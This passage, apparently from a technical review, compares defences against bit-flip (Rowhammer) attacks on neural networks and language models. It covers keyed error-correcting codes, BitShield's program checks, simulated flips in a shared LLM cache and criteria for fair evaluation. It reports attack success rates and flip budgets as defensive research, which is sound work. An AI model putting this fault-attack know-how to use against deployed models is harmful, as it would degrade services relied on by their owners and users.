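| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

Without a code, 26 flips raised this model's perplexity to about 12,000. With the code and a public layout, *SANAI* estimates that the same damage takes roughly 600 errors, or 23 times as many. The 600 figure is an interpolation between the tests at 260 and 650 errors.

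An attacker without the key achieved nothing at any budget tested. An attacker with a stolen key did more damage than one facing a public layout at four of the six budgets on Qwen2-0.5B, and at all four budgets where *SANAI* gives both figures for Llama-3.2-1B. At 1,300 errors, Llama's perplexity was 48.7 with the stolen key and 23.0 with the public layout. *SANAI* argues that the shuffle still helps after the key is stolen because each error does less damage. It cites the result at 650 errors, but most of its other results contradict the claim. Some of these differences are small, but an owner shouldn't rely on the shuffle once the key has leaked.

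The public-layout attack would be much harder on real memory than the simulation suggests. The 12 neighbouring INT8 weights in a codeword occupy 12 bytes, and even GPUThor produced at most three flips in any 16-byte block. An attacker limited to Rowhammer is unlikely to cause 13 errors in so small a space, while one who can write to memory freely can bypass the code. The 23-fold figure applies to an attacker who can cause more errors in a codeword than Rowhammer is likely to, but who can't write to memory freely.

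### Attacking the program instead

A code over the weights does not protect the program that uses them. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025; a different group from the FlipGuard and Q-resafe teams) tested 13 networks compiled into standalone programs, a common way to run networks on phones and in the cloud. They flipped every bit of the program code, one at a time. On average, 2.9% of these flips reduced accuracy to chance, and about four-fifths of those made the program give most inputs the same label.

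The dangerous bits were scattered through the whole program, so a defence that protected only a few parts of it would miss many of them. Storing the weights as integers didn't solve the problem either. In the three quantized networks, 0.5% to 2.2% of the bits were dangerous, but each program still had more than 11,000 of them.

Any software defence is also part of the program. If a detector compares checksums, flipping one bit of its code can make the program skip the comparison. The BitShield defence therefore makes its main check depend on intact code. The check uses gradients in the last layer to test whether the network is reaching its answer in roughly the way it did on the training data. Some of the numbers it needs are scrambled, and only the correct checksum of the program unscrambles them. If the code has changed, the result will probably fall outside the normal range and raise an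 alarm. BitShield also makes simpler checksum comparisons before each layer, which stop the program early if they find a change.

Chen and colleagues tested this against simulated attackers who knew the network, the defence and which memory bits they could flip. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points without raising an alarm or crashing the program.

| Target | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
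|---|---|---|
| Program code | 100% | 0% |
| Weights | 96.2% | 7.5% |

When the weight attacker avoided up to 90% of the bits that most affected the check, the success rate rose to 15.3%. The defence slowed the programs by 2.5% on average.

None of the 5,000 code attacks succeeded, partly because an attacker can flip so few bits. In 2,346 attempts, the attacker found no usable bit in the simulated memory. Another 2,511 set off one of the checks, and the remaining 143 did too little damage. The simulations did include very weak memory, with up to 65 flippable bits per million.

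### Attacking the cache

BitShield does not consider attacks on a network's temporary values, because the program overwrites them with each new input. Language-model services keep some of these values much longer, storing numbers for each token in a cache to avoid recomputing them. If many users' requests begin with the same instructions, the service can keep one copy of that part of the cache and use it for all of them.

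Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, simulated single bit flips in such a shared copy while the weights stayed intact. Using Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, they flipped bits in 30 randomly chosen numbers in the copy and counted how many previously correct answers changed, and how many of those became wrong. These results are for one of the two bit positions they studied in detail. At the other position, nearly the same share of the changed answers became wrong.

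| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Most changed answers to the programming problems were still correct, but more than half of the changed trivia answers were wrong. The trivia figure fell to 47% when Yamamoto and Matsuura allowed for misspelled and reworded answers. Some of the harm in multiple-choice reasoning is not specific to bit flips, since grouping the requests differently was enough to make 1.5% of answers wrong.

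In a fourth test, the shared instructions told the model to decline medical questions. After 11 of the 30 flips, it refused as required but then made a medical claim, always on the same two questions.

Almost all the harm was on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without a fault, so the wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore recommend checking the cache instead of the answers. In their earlier study, verifying a checksum on each cached block before every use caught all 120 injected flips with no false alarms and hardly slowed the service.

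Nobody has shown that Rowhammer can place a flip in a long-lived shared block, so this attack remains partly hypothetical. The simulation also covers only one model and one set of instructions. The maintainers of vLLM, the serving software in the test, declined the researchers' report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. But the checksum adds little overhead, and no protection for the weights would catch this kind of flip.

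### Does secrecy help?

Publishing the sensitivity map of an open model gives attackers little that they couldn't compute themselves. On a single graphics card, Rahaman and Bhunia's full 500-flip search took 25 minutes for a CIFAR network and one to three hours for an ImageNet network. Computing the map takes only 20 batches of images. Publishing the map and the list of protected weights also lets other researchers look for gaps in the defence.

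The owner of a private model can keep more secret than the owner of a public one, but attackers can learn much of that information from a related public model. In the vision-language tests described at the start, flips chosen using only the public language model also damaged the larger model built on it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* shows that attackers can choose damaging flips without knowing any parameter values, so keeping the weights and the map secret is not enough by itself.

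A random key is a better secret than a map because an attacker can recompute the map from the weights but can't work out the key from them. If the key leaks, the owner can choose another, rearrange the codewords and write new check bits without retraining the model.

The computer needs the key whenever it decodes the weights, so the owner has to store it where an attacker can't read it. *SANAI*'s hardware checker keeps its key in fuses on the chip and expands it with a simple generator. The paper acknowledges that anyone who sees enough of the generator's output can predict the rest. It suggests that a small cipher would fix this but would take up more chip area.

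### How much harder does a defence make the attack?

Accuracy after a fixed number of flips depends heavily on the number chosen. A more useful comparison fixes the damage and asks how much more the attacker has to do:

$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{\text{flips needed with the defence}}{\text{flips needed without it}} .$$

If damage means accuracy below 50%, the ordinary ResNet-18 in the first table was damaged within ten flips without a code and after 100 to 200 flips with one, so the code multiplied the number of flips needed by at least ten. The LEAN network with the same code stayed above 50% for all 500 flips in two of three runs, so in those runs the training multiplied the number needed by at least a further 2.5.

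That second factor depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. The second network, with its code, fell below 50% between 300 and 500 flips. LEAN needed more flips than that network, but how many more is unknown.

Counting flips also ignores how hard each one is to produce. Thirteen errors in one codeword are much harder to cause with Rowhammer than 13 flips anywhere in a model. Chen and colleagues accounted for some of this difficulty by limiting their attackers to bits that the simulated memory could flip. A fair comparison also gives both defences the same storage and running time, since a code that protects 40% of the weights should outlast one that protects 1%.

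### What a fair test includes

In a fair test, the attacker gets the finished, protected model and runs a new search on it. The attacker should know the map and the code, but not a key that the owner can realistically keep secret, and should be free to change any weight. The defence has to actually run, because a simulation that assumes repair succeeds would miss a codeword with too many errors to correct. The tests described above each meet some of these conditions.

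| Test | Attacker knew the defence | Attacker planned around it | Attacker could change any weight | Defence actually ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAN with a 1% code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *SANAI*, 500 flips on classifiers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *SANAI*, code-aware attack on language models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| BitShield | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even an attacker who meets every condition may use a poor search method. Rahaman and Bhunia's search takes the most damaging flip at each step, and they acknowledge that choosing several flips together across codewords could work better. Training can also hide dangerous weights from a gradient-based search, so a test should include at least one attack that ranks weights without using gradients.

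The attacker's search should continue until it succeeds. If it stops earlier, the result is only a lower limit on the number of flips the attacker needs, as with the LEAN networks that were still intact after 500 flips. Tests should also cover several training runs of each defence and, if it uses a key, several keys. Competing methods should keep their original training recipes.

The most useful missing test would be to run *SANAI*'s code against an attacker who knows how it works and can also flip any weight it leaves uncovered.
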